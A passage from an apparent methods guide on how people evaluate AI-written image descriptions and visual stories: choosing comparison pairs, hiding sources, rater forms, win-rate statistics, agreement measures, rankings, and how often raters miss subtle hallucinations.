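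Pairs can also be easy or hard. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a study of creative visual ideas from text-only models, used provisional rankings to choose six pairs for each task. Some matched a top answer with a bottom one, some matched two middling answers, and some set one strength against another, such as vivid expression against novelty. For the barbecue, a pair of the last kind might set a lively story with one false detail against a dull story with none. Raters' choices on such pairs show how they weigh accuracy against interest. Easy pairs help identify raters who may not be paying attention.

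However, hand-picked pairs cannot give a fair win rate, which requires choosing pairs without regard to which text seems better. *Devils in Question Relay* (2026), which tested models that take both sound and video, followed this rule when sampling pairs of captions for people to judge.

### A model or a person as the rival

The rival text should match the question that the study is meant to answer. Someone choosing between two models should compare those two, while someone testing a change to a model should compare versions with and without it, so that little else differs. *Informative Visual Storytelling with Cross-modal Rules* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2019) tested a change by comparing a full model, which received a list of words inferred from the photographs, such as "stadium" and "pitcher", with the same model without the list.

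A human text can serve as a fixed standard, but its quality depends on who wrote it and how. Garg and colleagues wrote new descriptions for 100 photographs from DOCCI, the source of the human descriptions in CapArena. Several people worked on each description in turn, starting from a model's draft. Raters judged the new description more comprehensive in 52% of cases and the DOCCI one in 10%. They also preferred the new one on hallucinations, by 47% to 12%. The human writers GPT-4o matched in CapArena had therefore produced descriptions that other people could clearly improve.

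Cheng and colleagues give examples of details those writers missed. GPT-4o described a puppy's red leash as attached to its collar and trailing across the grass, while the person wrote only that it led to the bottom of the image. In a picture of a yacht, GPT-4o mentioned a poster in a window that the person had left out.

Comparing a model's story with a human one raises another difficulty, because people usually write shorter stories than models and go further beyond what the pictures show. A rater who prefers the human story to Story B may dislike the guitar, or may simply enjoy the human writer's style. A second model's story is a better comparison for finding false details, while a human story is better for learning how far models are from good storytelling.

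### Hiding the source and matching length

Raters should not know who or what wrote each text. All the comparisons of descriptions and stories above hid the source or at least shuffled the order. Garg and colleagues labelled the two descriptions A and B and switched them at random, so that neither knowing the source nor preferring one position could consistently bias the results.

Removing names may not be enough to hide which model wrote a description. In one of Cheng and colleagues' pairs, the description by Llama 3.2 includes a bold heading, "Mural", while GPT-4o's is ordinary prose. An annotator who had seen a few hundred examples might learn to recognise the models by such habits. Converting everything to plain paragraphs solves this, unless the formatting is part of what readers will see.

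Position can matter as well. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, every annotator chose image A more than half the time, with rates from 52.8% to 70.0%. The better images may have been in that position more often, or people may have leaned towards the first option. Random order would make it possible to tell, because over many pairs each system should appear equally often on each side. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), in which people compared pairs of images, showed every annotator the same 350 pairs but shuffled the order and the left and right sides separately for each person. Their answers could then be compared pair by pair without giving everyone the same position bias.

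Length is harder to control. The descriptions that Garg and colleagues collected were about 60% longer than DOCCI's, so raters may have judged them more comprehensive partly because they were longer. Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce length differences through their prompts and guidelines. Even so, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote descriptions nearly three times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in the automated version of their test, and longer text still had an advantage in the human votes.

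The most direct solution is to give both systems the same word limit. For the barbecue, that could be five sentences of no more than 12 words each. This makes error counts easier to compare, because neither story has much more text in which errors could appear. But it hides a real difference if one system normally writes three times as much as the other. A study of how the systems behave in practice should let them write at their usual lengths, record those lengths, and check whether the longer text wins more often.

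### One question or several

In CapArena, annotators judged accuracy, coverage and length in a single vote. This is quick and makes ranking easy, but the vote alone doesn't show why a description won. In one pair, an annotator chose the second of two descriptions of a car showroom and explained in a note that the first contained "baseless speculation". The first description had made the unsupported claim that cars parked outside showed that the dealership had a large inventory.

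In another pair, both descriptions of a toy car accurately covered its appearance and surroundings, and the annotator called it a tie. But one ended by saying that the toy provided "a safe and playful environment for imaginative play". A reader who wanted to know what was in the picture did not need that remark, and the tie does not record it.

Garg and colleagues instead asked separately about comprehensiveness, specificity, hallucinations, the quality of the opening summary, and how human the writing seemed. For hallucinations, the better description was factually correct and avoided assumptions the image did not support.

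A comparison of two models best shows why the separate question is useful. Garg and colleagues trained one copy of PaLI-3, a small Google model, on their own descriptions and another on descriptions from the DCI dataset. The table combines strong and slight preferences.

| Criterion | DCI-trained model better | No preference | *ImageInWords*-trained model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 17% | 24% | 59% |
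| Specificity | 16% | 14% | 70% |
| Hallucinations | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| Opening summary | 20% | 9% | 71% |
| Human-like writing | 16% | 13% | 71% |

The model trained on the longer, richer descriptions won easily on four criteria but lost on hallucinations. If raters had given one overall vote, it would probably have won, and the increase in false details could have gone unnoticed.

Even this question does not tell the rater whether to compare the number of errors or the error rate. A description with three errors in 300 words has more errors than one with two in 100 words, but a lower error rate. The question also combines details that the picture contradicts with details that can't be verified from it, which would be a problem if the text were a story.

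Answering separate questions also takes time. Garg and colleagues report 15 to 20 minutes for each comparison of two texts of more than 100 words, roughly seven times as long as in CapArena. Some of that extra time probably went into more careful checking, but nobody has measured how much.

### What "relevance" asks in storytelling studies

Researchers who evaluate visual stories usually ask about several qualities, but they often treat accuracy and staying on topic as one quality. Li and colleagues asked five workers to compare two stories for each of 150 photo sequences. They defined a relevant story as one that "accurately describes what is happening" in the images and covers the correct topic. The full model's stories received 45.9% of the votes on relevance and the competing stories 31.4%, while 22.7% were neutral.

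Those votes do not show whether the full model made fewer false claims. Suppose one story about photograph 2 includes "They grilled steaks over the fire" and another includes "They had a lovely day." The first sentence is on topic but wrong about the food, while the second fits the photograph but could describe almost any outing. Two raters could both follow the definition of relevance and still choose different stories.

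Song, Paperno and Gatt (2024) had the same difficulty with scores in *Context-aware Visual Storytelling with Visual Prefix Tuning and Contrastive Learning*. They recruited 75 people through Prolific, an online research platform, to rate stories from eight sources, one of them human. Each person scored 32 stories from 1 to 5 on correspondence with the images, coherence, interest and detail. The instructions defined correspondence as how accurately and reasonably a story "corresponds to or is relevant to" the pictures, but the question beside each story was only how accurately it narrated them.

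Human stories averaged 4.10 on this scale, and the best model version averaged 3.20. The 0.9 points that the human stories lost could reflect false details, harmless inventions or generic sentences. One of Song and colleagues' models ended a story about a fair with the friends attending a baseball and bowling tournament, which none of the photographs showed. They regard the sentence as a relevant and imaginative addition, but a rater could just as reasonably have called it a false account of the day.

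Scoring stories individually is practical when comparing every pair would require many more ratings. Song and colleagues needed 2,400 rating pages for 100 photo sequences, with about three ratings per story. Comparing all 28 possible pairs for each sequence, with three raters per pair, would have taken 8,400. However, raters spent a median of about 38 seconds on each story, which is not long for checking five photographs and answering four questions.

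| Study | What raters judged | Where false details counted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Two descriptions, one overall choice | Part of the overall choice, with a heavy penalty | 142 seconds a pair |
| Garg and colleagues | Two descriptions, five criteria | A separate question | 15 to 20 minutes a pair |
| Li and colleagues | Two stories, three criteria | Part of relevance | Not reported |
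| Song and colleagues | One story, four scores | Part of correspondence | About 38 seconds a story |

### Ties and reasons

There is a case for making raters choose instead of allowing ties. Tang and colleagues suspect that best-worst scaling worked well on CNN/DailyMail because it forced workers to distinguish between similar summaries, whereas a rating scale let them give both a 5. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* suggests that too many ties can hide real differences. Its tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and annotators who chose more ties agreed less with the group. This correlation does not prove that banning ties would help, because annotators who found the task harder may have both chosen more ties and disagreed more.

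Raters comparing stories for false details need the option to call a tie. If neither story contradicts the photographs, a rater forced to choose has to invent a difference, probably based on style. Across six comparisons by Garg and colleagues, raters had no preference on hallucinations between 23% and 48% of the time. These ties need to be split into "neither has errors" and "both are equally bad", because the two call for different action. Surikuchi and colleagues made a similar distinction by letting raters call two stories similarly fine or similarly bad.

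Asking for reasons slows raters down, and a general request such as "Explain your choice" may produce answers like "It flows better." It is more useful to ask raters to copy the false words, give the number of the photograph and write a correction. Another person can then check the claim in seconds. In a study with thousands of pairs, it may be enough to ask for this on a random tenth of them, provided raters don't know in advance which ones.

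### How many raters, and how expert

If the goal is only to find out which system people prefer, it is usually better to collect votes on more pictures than to collect more votes per picture. Ten people judging the same picture of a barbecue provide a lot of information about that picture, but little about how the systems compare on birthdays or football matches. Some pairs still need a second rater to measure agreement, as with the 400 pairs that Cheng and colleagues repeated.

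Reliable results on individual pairs require more people. Suppose each rater has an 80% chance of choosing the better text, independently of the others. A majority of three would be right about 90% of the time, and a majority of five about 94%. For listing errors, pooling all the raters' marks works better than requiring a majority. If each rater has a 60% chance of noticing the guitar, the chance that at least one of three notices it is about 94%, but the chance that at least two do is only 65%. The true gains are smaller because a detail that fools one rater is likely to fool others.

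How much expertise raters need depends on the pictures. Almost anyone can check whether two men have a guitar. Garg and colleagues found that describing artworks required specialist vocabulary. They spent a month training a pool of more than 20 people with backgrounds in fields such as art, history, photography and creative writing. Some of these people may have both written and judged descriptions, in which case they may have favoured texts that followed their own training. Cheng and colleagues used authors as annotators, which carries a similar risk even with the sources hidden. It is safer to recruit raters who have no stake in the result and do not know what the researchers expect.

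Clear criteria can matter as much as expertise. In *Devils in Question Relay*, pairs of human judges agreed on 93% of comparisons of sound captions and 90% of comparisons of video captions. A tie counted as agreement only when both judges chose it. The judges had one reference listing what each caption should cover and another listing what it should leave out. Such lists make agreement easier, but they could mislead raters of stories. If the list for photograph 4 included the men and the dog but not a cup on the grass, a rater might mark a true sentence about the cup as false.

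Practice examples are a safer aid. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* gave annotators examples of answers that were useful but clichéd, vivid but off-task, or unusual but vague, to teach them to judge each quality separately. For the barbecue, one practice story could be accurate but dull, another lively but wrong about the food, and a third accurate but with an irrelevant passage about firewood.

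### A form for the barbecue stories

The form below applies the proposed rules for stories. It calls the texts Story 1 and Story 2 because the order changes from rater to rater. The rater first reads these instructions:

> You will see five photographs in order and two stories about them, written for people who were not at the barbecue and would enjoy reading about it. A story may invent names, thoughts, feelings, causes and times of day, but it may not contradict a photograph or change who is present or what visibly happens. If the photographs give good evidence for something, accept it. Before reading, look at each photograph and note the people, objects and actions. Then check every sentence against its own photograph and the rest of the set. Do not prefer a story because it is longer.

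The rater then answers six questions. The last column shows how a rater might answer after seeing Story B as Story 1 and Story A as Story 2.

| Question | Answers offered | Sample response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which details break the rules above? Copy the words, give the photograph number and write a correction. Add C if a photograph contradicts the detail, or N if the story adds a person or event with no evidence. | A list for each story, or "None found" | Story 1: "steaks", photograph 2, "hot dogs", C; "played guitar", photograph 4, "sat beside a dog", C. Story 2: None found |
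| 2. Which story has fewer or less serious errors of this kind? | Story 1 clearly; Story 1 slightly; Story 2 slightly; Story 2 clearly; equal, neither has errors; equal, both have errors | Story 2 clearly |
| 3. Which sentences could you remove without losing anything the story needs, including its mood? Ignore whether they are true. | A list for each story, or "None found" | Story 1: "Fire pits need dry wood to burn well." Story 2: None found |
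| 4. Which story keeps to its purpose better? | Story 1 clearly; Story 1 slightly; Story 2 slightly; Story 2 clearly; equal, both do; equal, neither does | Story 2 clearly |
| 5. Which story is better overall for the intended reader? | Story 1 clearly; Story 1 slightly; Story 2 slightly; Story 2 clearly; equal, both good; equal, both poor | Story 2 clearly |
| 6. What most influenced your answer to question 5? Does either story leave out anything important? | Free text | "Story 2 has a proper ending. Story 1 leaves out the dog and Story 2 leaves out the two men." |

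The overall question, question 5, comes last so that raters have already looked for errors when they answer it. This order suits a study meant to find false details. If the study is meant to learn what ordinary readers like, question 5 should come first, because most readers do not check a story sentence by sentence before deciding whether they enjoyed it.

Suppose someone then corrects the steaks and the guitar in Story B but leaves the sentence about firewood. The answer to question 2 should change to "equal, neither has errors", while Story A should still win on question 4. Story A might also still win overall because of its ending, so a form with only question 5 could make the corrections seem to have had no effect.

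## Counting the votes and reading the raters' reasons

Suppose a team uses the form to compare two models, System A and System B, on 100 sets of photographs. Each system writes one story per set, and one rater judges each pair of stories. After merging the "clearly" and "slightly" answers about overall quality, the team counts 48 wins for System A, 32 for System B and 20 ties. These numbers, like the barbecue example, are invented.

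### The win rate and its interval

System A's win rate is 48% if the team divides its wins by all 100 pairs, 60% if it leaves out ties, and 58% if it counts each tie as half a win. Researchers use all three methods, so they need to state how they treated ties. Leaving ties out makes sense for testing which system people prefer, because a tie favours neither, but researchers should still report the share of ties with the result. For example, 600 wins, 400 losses and 9,000 ties also give a 60% win rate with ties left out, though the raters saw a difference in only 10% of pairs.

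Another 100 sets of photographs would give a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a win rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed win rate (0.6), *n* is the number of untied pairs (80) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 0.595 ± 0.105, or about 49% to 70%.

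The more familiar method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives nearly the same answer here but is less reliable in small studies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that with 100 observations, this method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The choice matters most for rare errors. If System B made no counting errors in 80 stories, the familiar interval would run from 0% to 0%, as if miscounting were impossible, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 5%.

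The exact sign test asks how often a split at least as uneven as 48 to 32 would occur if raters were equally likely to choose either system:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=48}^{80}\binom{80}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{80} \approx 0.09$$

By the usual cut-off of 0.05, the team has not shown that people prefer System A. The systems may still not be equally good, because the interval runs from a very slight preference for System B to a strong preference for System A.

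A team that has to choose a system today could still reasonably choose System A. If we assume before the study that every true win rate is equally likely, the votes give about a 96% probability that raters prefer System A. This figure depends on that assumption, and it looks stronger than the sign test result partly because it covers only one direction.

### How many pairs a study needs

With 80 untied pairs, a system needs at least 50 wins to pass the sign test. If the true preference were 60:40, System A would get that many only a little more than a third of the time, so the study was likely to be inconclusive.

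Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of untied votes a study needs:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

In this formula, *δ* is how far the true win rate is from 50%, *α* is the significance level, and 1 − *β* is the power, or the chance of detecting a real preference. For a 60:40 preference, a 0.05 level and 80% power, the formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.1²), or about 196 untied pairs. Using the exact variance of a 60:40 split gives 194. If a fifth of pairs end in ties, the team needs about 243 pairs in total.

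The number of untied votes needed to detect a preference rises quickly as the preference gets weaker. Detecting a 55:45 preference takes about 785. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, the median human evaluation covers 100 texts. A study with 100 untied votes has 80% power to detect only preferences of about 64:36 or stronger.

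Small preferences are common. Lee examined 34 pairs of models, each with at least 200 untied votes, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. In six pairs, the preference was no stronger than 60:40. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 untied votes to see whether the main study is feasible, though a pilot that small gives only a rough estimate. The team should then fix the number of pairs before the main study starts, because adding pairs until *p* falls below 0.05 makes false alarms more likely.

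### Several votes on one pair

Suppose three raters judge each of the 100 pairs, giving 144 votes for System A, 96 for System B and 60 ties. The win rate is still 60%. If the team treats the votes as independent, the interval narrows to 54% to 66%, and the sign test gives a *p* of about 0.002.

The votes are not independent, because raters judging the same pair see the same guitar and the same missing ending. If the three raters always agreed, the extra 200 votes would add nothing to the first 100. In practice they add something, but less than votes on 200 new pairs would. With three votes per pair and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance is 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2 times what it would be with independent votes. The 240 untied votes would then give about as much information as 120 independent ones.

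The team can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole pairs:

1. Draw 100 pairs at random from the original 100, putting each back after drawing it, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all three votes for every pair drawn.
3. Calculate the win rate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals computed by resampling were too narrow in small studies, so an interval from such a study that only just excludes 50% should count as borderline.

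Votes by the same person are also related, since one rater may always favour lively stories. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect with 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They simulated two systems, one of which matched the raters less well, and compared them using 5,000 ratings. The *p*-value was 0.045 when the resampling kept each person's ratings together and 0.019 when it ignored who gave each rating. If every rater judges every pair, the team should resample the raters as well as the pairs. If groups of raters judge separate batches, it should resample whole batches.

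Researchers disagree about whether a fixed number of votes is better spent on more items or on more votes per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that judging each document in a set once gave more stable rankings than judging half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible. The second paper looked at how responses to the same item vary, which can't be measured with one vote per item. More pairs are still the better default for a simple win rate, but a study of how opinions divide over one invented detail needs many raters for each story.

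### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a second rater judges all 100 pairs, also gives 48 votes to System A, 32 to System B and 20 ties, and matches the first rater on 68 pairs. Raw agreement is 0.68. Some of those matches would have happened even if both raters had answered at random in these proportions. The expected agreement is the sum of the squared shares:

$$p_e = 0.48^2 + 0.32^2 + 0.20^2 = 0.373$$

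Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.68 - 0.373}{1 - 0.373} \approx 0.49$$

Here *pₒ* is the raw agreement. If the two raters had used the answers in different proportions, we would multiply their shares for each answer. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes agreement values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. By that convention, 0.49 is too low, but the convention does not account for what the raters were judging. Careful raters can disagree about which story is better, but they should rarely disagree about whether photograph 4 contains a guitar. The team should therefore calculate agreement separately for each question on the form. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide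 to choosing agreement measures, warns that values from different measures are not always comparable, and that measures of overlap between marked passages have no standard scale.

Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. Suppose two raters each find no miscounting in 95% of stories and agree on 95% of the stories. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, so kappa is only 0.47, slightly below the value for the raters who agreed on 68 pairs in 100. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected figures for this reason.

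### Ranking more than two systems

With two systems, the win rate is enough. With more, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, as Cheng and colleagues did in CapArena. It gives each system a strength, *β*, and predicts the result of any pairing from the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\beta_A}}{e^{\beta_A} + e^{\beta_B}}$$

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If System A beats System B 60% of the time, the gap between their strengths is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, on the log-odds scale. If System B also beats System C 60% of the time, the two gaps add up to 0.811. The model then predicts that System A will beat System C 69% of the time, even if raters never compared the two directly.

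Ties affect the estimate. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) counts each tie as half a win for each system. This changes System A's rate to 58% and shrinks the gap to 0.32. Levtsov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, found that pairwise rankings need more comparisons to stabilize when ties are frequent.

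A ranking is unwarranted when the data cannot separate the systems. The 49% to 70% interval for System A translates into a gap of between −0.04 and 0.85, which includes zero, so the result is too inconclusive to place System A above System B. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of synthetic voices in Indian languages, refitted the model to 500 resamples of the votes and ranked one system above another only if their intervals did not overlap. This rule is cautious, because two systems can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly.

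The model can also be wrong when preferences are circular. Raters might prefer A to B for its livelier stories, B to C for its better endings, and C to A because C makes fewer mistakes. No single set of strength scores can reproduce all three preferences. Before publishing a ranking, the team should compare the model's predictions with the actual win rate for each pairing.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that, in 1.14 million untied votes from Chatbot Arena, votes between two versions of a model were 1.37 times as decisive as votes between unrelated models. The ratio fell to 1.19 when ties counted as half wins. The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for this difference, so a direct comparison of two versions is a safer test of whether a change has reduced false details than their positions in a large ranking.

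### Checking a published comparison of stories

Liu, Lapata and Keller (2023), in *Visual Storytelling with Question-Answer Plans*, tested a model that plans before it writes. For each sentence, it first produces questions and answers about what the sentence should cover. They chose 100 photo sequences and paired this model's stories with stories from three other sources:

- PR-VIST, an earlier system that plans a story with a graph
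- VP-BART, the same underlying model without the questions and answers
- human writers

That made 300 pairs. Nine native English speakers gave three judgements for each pair, or 900 in total. The table shows some of the results for the planning model. The last column leaves out ties.

| Opponent | Criterion | Won | Lost | Tied | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-VIST | Overall | 58.1% | 25.6% | 16.2% | 69% |
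| PR-VIST | Interest | 70.5% | 19.2% | 10.3% | 79% |
| PR-VIST | Grounding | 50.9% | 40.6% | 8.5% | 56% |
| VP-BART | Overall | 42.6% | 41.5% | 15.9% | 51% |
| VP-BART | Interest | 55.5% | 38.1% | 6.4% | 59% |
| VP-BART | Grounding | 45.1% | 41.7% | 13.2% | 52% |
| Human | Overall | 12.6% | 80.0% | 7.4% | 14% |
| Human | Grounding | 7.8% | 79.6% | 12.6% | 9% |

Each opponent has 100 pairs and about 300 votes. The overall win over PR-VIST is convincing. The interval for the win rate would be about 63% to 75% if the untied votes were independent. Even if the three votes on each pair were always identical, leaving about 84 independent votes, it would be about 59% to 78%.

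Against VP-BART, the planning model led by only about three votes in 300, although Liu and colleagues write that raters preferred its stories overall. The confidence interval for its share of the votes is about 45% to 57% even if every vote is independent, and a sign test gives a *p* of about 0.9, so the votes do not establish a preference for either model.

Grounding is the criterion most closely related to false details, but the evidence for it is weaker than the overall result suggests. The planning model's 56% win rate against PR-VIST on grounding has an interval of about 50% to 61%, before allowing for repeated votes. Its large overall lead probably comes mainly from more interesting stories. Liu and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also considers the size of differences, so their significance results may differ from those of the sign test. They do not state whether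 they first combined the three votes on each pair.

Grounding covered more than false details. Raters ticked each sentence that accurately described one of the images, and left a sentence unticked if it contained something invented, matched no image or was too vague. Publishing the reasons for each unticked sentence would have let readers separate the false sentences from the vague ones.

In one set of stories from the paper, about a market, VP-BART's story mentions many kinds of fruit, says they were expensive and ends with the narrator going home. Liu and colleagues call it accurate but plain. The planning model's story adds various types of pepper and a taxi ride home. A reader checking these stories would have to look for the peppers and a taxi in the images, and decide whether the price of the fruit is an acceptable inference.

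Liu and colleagues also tried removing items from the plan if image-recognition software had not detected them. In the original version of a story about a work meeting, the narrator's boss invites him along and talks about improving the company. The filtered version contains sentences such as "Everyone was listening" and "Everyone was taking notes." It has fewer invented details, but many readers would find it duller.

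### Sorting the raters' reasons

Reading the raters' reasons takes as much care as counting the votes. The procedure below is a proposal, because the studies of descriptions and stories discussed so far include no tested method for this step.

Someone who doesn't know which system wrote which story splits each rater's answer into separate reasons. For example, "Story 2 has a proper ending and Story 1 gets the food wrong" contains two reasons. The same person then labels each reason by type and checks any detail it mentions against the photographs. The table applies this to possible comments about Story B.

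| Rater's reason | Type | Check against the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| "Those men aren't playing guitar." | Contradicted detail | Correct: they are sitting beside a dog |
| "Nobody is wearing red." | Contradicted detail | Mistaken: the woman in photograph 3 is |
| "Why tell me about firewood?" | Irrelevant detail | The sentence adds nothing to the story |
| "It just stops." | Omission | Correct: no sentence covers photograph 5 |
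| "The other one flows better." | Style | Nothing to check |

The check matters because raters make mistakes too. The complaint about the red jacket should stay in the record as a reason for the vote but not count as an error by System B. If the photographs don't show whether a complaint is correct, it should go in a separate column for unverifiable details, where the rules for stories determine whether the detail was acceptable.

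A second person should sort at least a sample of the reasons independently. If the two sorters often disagree about a type, its definition needs revising. They may also need to add a type, such as one for stories that mix up two people. If they do, they should recheck the reasons they have already sorted.

Counting the pairs in which a reason appears is safer than counting how many times raters mention it, because one talkative rater or one memorable detail could dominate a count of mentions.

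Raters' reasons also don't fully explain their votes. A rater may choose a story on a general impression and then look for a mistake to justify the choice. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* tried to limit this by locking each overall vote before showing raters the detailed questions. The form for the barbecue stories asks for the overall vote last, so its raters probably give errors more weight than an ordinary reader would.

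### How a system can win with more errors

Raters mention only the errors they notice and think worth reporting. To count errors fairly, the team needs people to mark the errors in both stories of every pair, or of a random sample of pairs.

Suppose the team does this for all 100 pairs and finds at least one contradicted detail in 34 of System A's stories and 19 of System B's. The table combines these results with the original votes.

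| Which story has a contradicted detail? | A preferred | B preferred | Tie | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 9 | 12 | 4 | 25 |
| Only B's | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Neither | 27 | 15 | 14 | 56 |
| Total | 48 | 32 | 20 | 100 |

System A makes more errors than System B but still wins more votes. Raters do seem to penalise errors, because System B wins more often when only System A's story has one. But more than half the pairs contain no contradicted details. System A wins those 27 to 15, perhaps because its stories are livelier or have better endings, and this lead outweighs the votes it loses through errors.

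The evidence about errors is also stronger than the evidence about preference. In 25 pairs only System A's story has an error, and in 10 only System B's does. A sign test on those 35 pairs gives a *p* of about 0.02, compared with 0.09 for the overall votes. A report that gave only the 60% win rate would leave out the difference in errors, which is the clearer finding and matters more to someone who needs accurate descriptions.

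Votes also don't show how serious an error is. A story with one wrong colour and a story with six invented people can each lose only one vote. Levtsov found that average scores can underrate a strong model that makes rare but serious errors, while pairwise comparisons penalise those errors less. The lighter penalty may be acceptable for party stories but may be too light for picture descriptions written for readers who cannot see the pictures.

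The team should report wins, losses and ties alongside the number of stories with errors, the total number of errors and the length of the texts. It should list irrelevant sentences and omissions in separate rows. To combine everything into one score, the team would have to decide how many irrelevant sentences are as bad as one guitar that isn't in the image, and readers may disagree with that decision.

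### Reading the ties and split votes

The five ties in which only one story has an error are worth checking closely, because the rater may have missed the error or thought that something else in the story made up for it. The 14 ties with no contradicted details may be pairs of equally good stories or equally dull ones. The form has separate answers for these two cases, as did the one used by Surikuchi and colleagues.

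Ties may depend on the pictures as well as the systems. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three sets of chatbot comparisons in which 30% to 40% of votes were ties. Ties were about 1.4 times as common for very easy questions, and similarly for highly objective ones. In the same way, two systems might both write accurate stories about five clear photographs of a birthday cake but differ greatly on harder scenes. Many ties on easy pictures are a reason to test harder ones before calling the systems equal.

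When raters disagree about a pair, the minority's reasons are worth reading too. If two raters choose Story B for its pleasant style and a third rejects it because of the guitar, the third has found the error. The majority vote still shows which story people preferred, but it should not be used to decide whether the men had a guitar. If raters split over whether "Anna" is acceptable, the team may instead need to clarify the rules.

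### Choosing examples to publish

The most memorable pair is rarely typical. In the constructed result, the most common outcome is a win for System A with no contradicted detail in either story. Readers who saw only the story with the elaborate invented concert would get the wrong idea of both systems.

One solution is to draw examples at random from each row of the table and state how many pairs each row contains. The team might print two of the 56 pairs without contradicted details, one of the 25 in which only System A made an error, and one from each other row. Each example should include the photographs, both complete stories, every vote and reason, and the result of checking the details.

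The team can add striking cases if it labels them and explains why it chose them. A rare error may be worth including because it could cause harm or because it shows a weakness that the random examples miss. One of the nine pairs that System A won even though only its text contained an error would be especially useful, because readers could check the photographs and decide whether they would have voted the same way.

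## What raters miss and what sways them

The error counts for System A and System B depend on the people who checked the stories. Raters miss errors even with the photograph in front of them. If one system's errors are easier to miss than the other's, that system will look more accurate than it is.

### Obvious and elusive errors

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, measured how often people notice false statements about pictures. They recruited 65 volunteers and had five different people check each picture and its text, with a limit of 20 seconds. When the time ran out, the system submitted any answer the volunteer had selected and counted a blank as wrong. The researchers then sorted the false statements into two groups.

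| Raters who were right | Median response time | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five of five | Any | Obvious |
| Three of five | Over 12 seconds | Elusive |
| Three of five | 12 seconds or less | Neither |
| Two or fewer of five | Any | Elusive |

An elusive error is one that people often miss or find only slowly. The dataset has 1,114 items with obvious errors, 715 with elusive errors and 899 with no errors.

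For a picture of a boy with a goose, every rater rejected a claim about a toy gun that was not there, but only 40% rejected the claim that the boy's pacifier was a blue candy. The guitar in Story B is like the toy gun, a fairly large object that is absent. The steaks are more like the candy, because photograph 2 does show food and a rater has to notice which kind.

The method came from an earlier study, *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which collected 4,470 responses from 40 volunteers. It set a stricter task, in which each false text contained exactly one wrong word and the volunteers had 15 seconds to find it. When a text called a boat wooden, only 20% of them caught the error. The median response took 2.3 seconds, so the typical rater accepted the claim almost at once. Allowing a minute would probably have made little difference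 to that rater.

The two papers describe elusive errors differently. The earlier one links elusive errors to materials, fine attributes and small-scale relations, and obvious errors to the scene as a whole. In the later, larger dataset, the researchers sorted the wrong words into six types and found nearly the same mix among obvious and elusive errors. Warning raters only about colours and materials would therefore not be enough, because they can also miss errors in objects and actions.

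The labels are rough because only five people judged each item. If 60% of all people would catch an error, there is about a 32% chance that two or fewer of five random raters catch it and a 34% chance that four or more do, so the same error could easily get either label. For example, a claim that the sky above the boat was cloudless has a detection rate of 100% in the earlier paper and 80% in the later one.

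It is also unclear whether obvious and elusive errors have different causes inside a model. In the earlier study, Pang and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on true and false statements and removed the pattern associated with each kind of error. If the causes were separate, removing the "elusive" pattern should have helped most with elusive errors. At the settings they selected, this happened in only one of three models. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing the "obvious" pattern cut wrong judgements on elusive items by 25 percentage points, compared with 17 for the "elusive" pattern. Comparisons across other settings fit their theory better. For now, "elusive" is safer as a description of how people respond to an error than of how the model made it.

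### Training can make the remaining errors harder to see

In the later study, Pang and colleagues compared the base version of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. They trained one with rewards for correct answers only. For the other, they added a penalty for wrong answers that grew with the share of people who had misjudged the item. An error that only 20% of people caught had a weight of 0.8, while one that everybody caught had a weight of 0.

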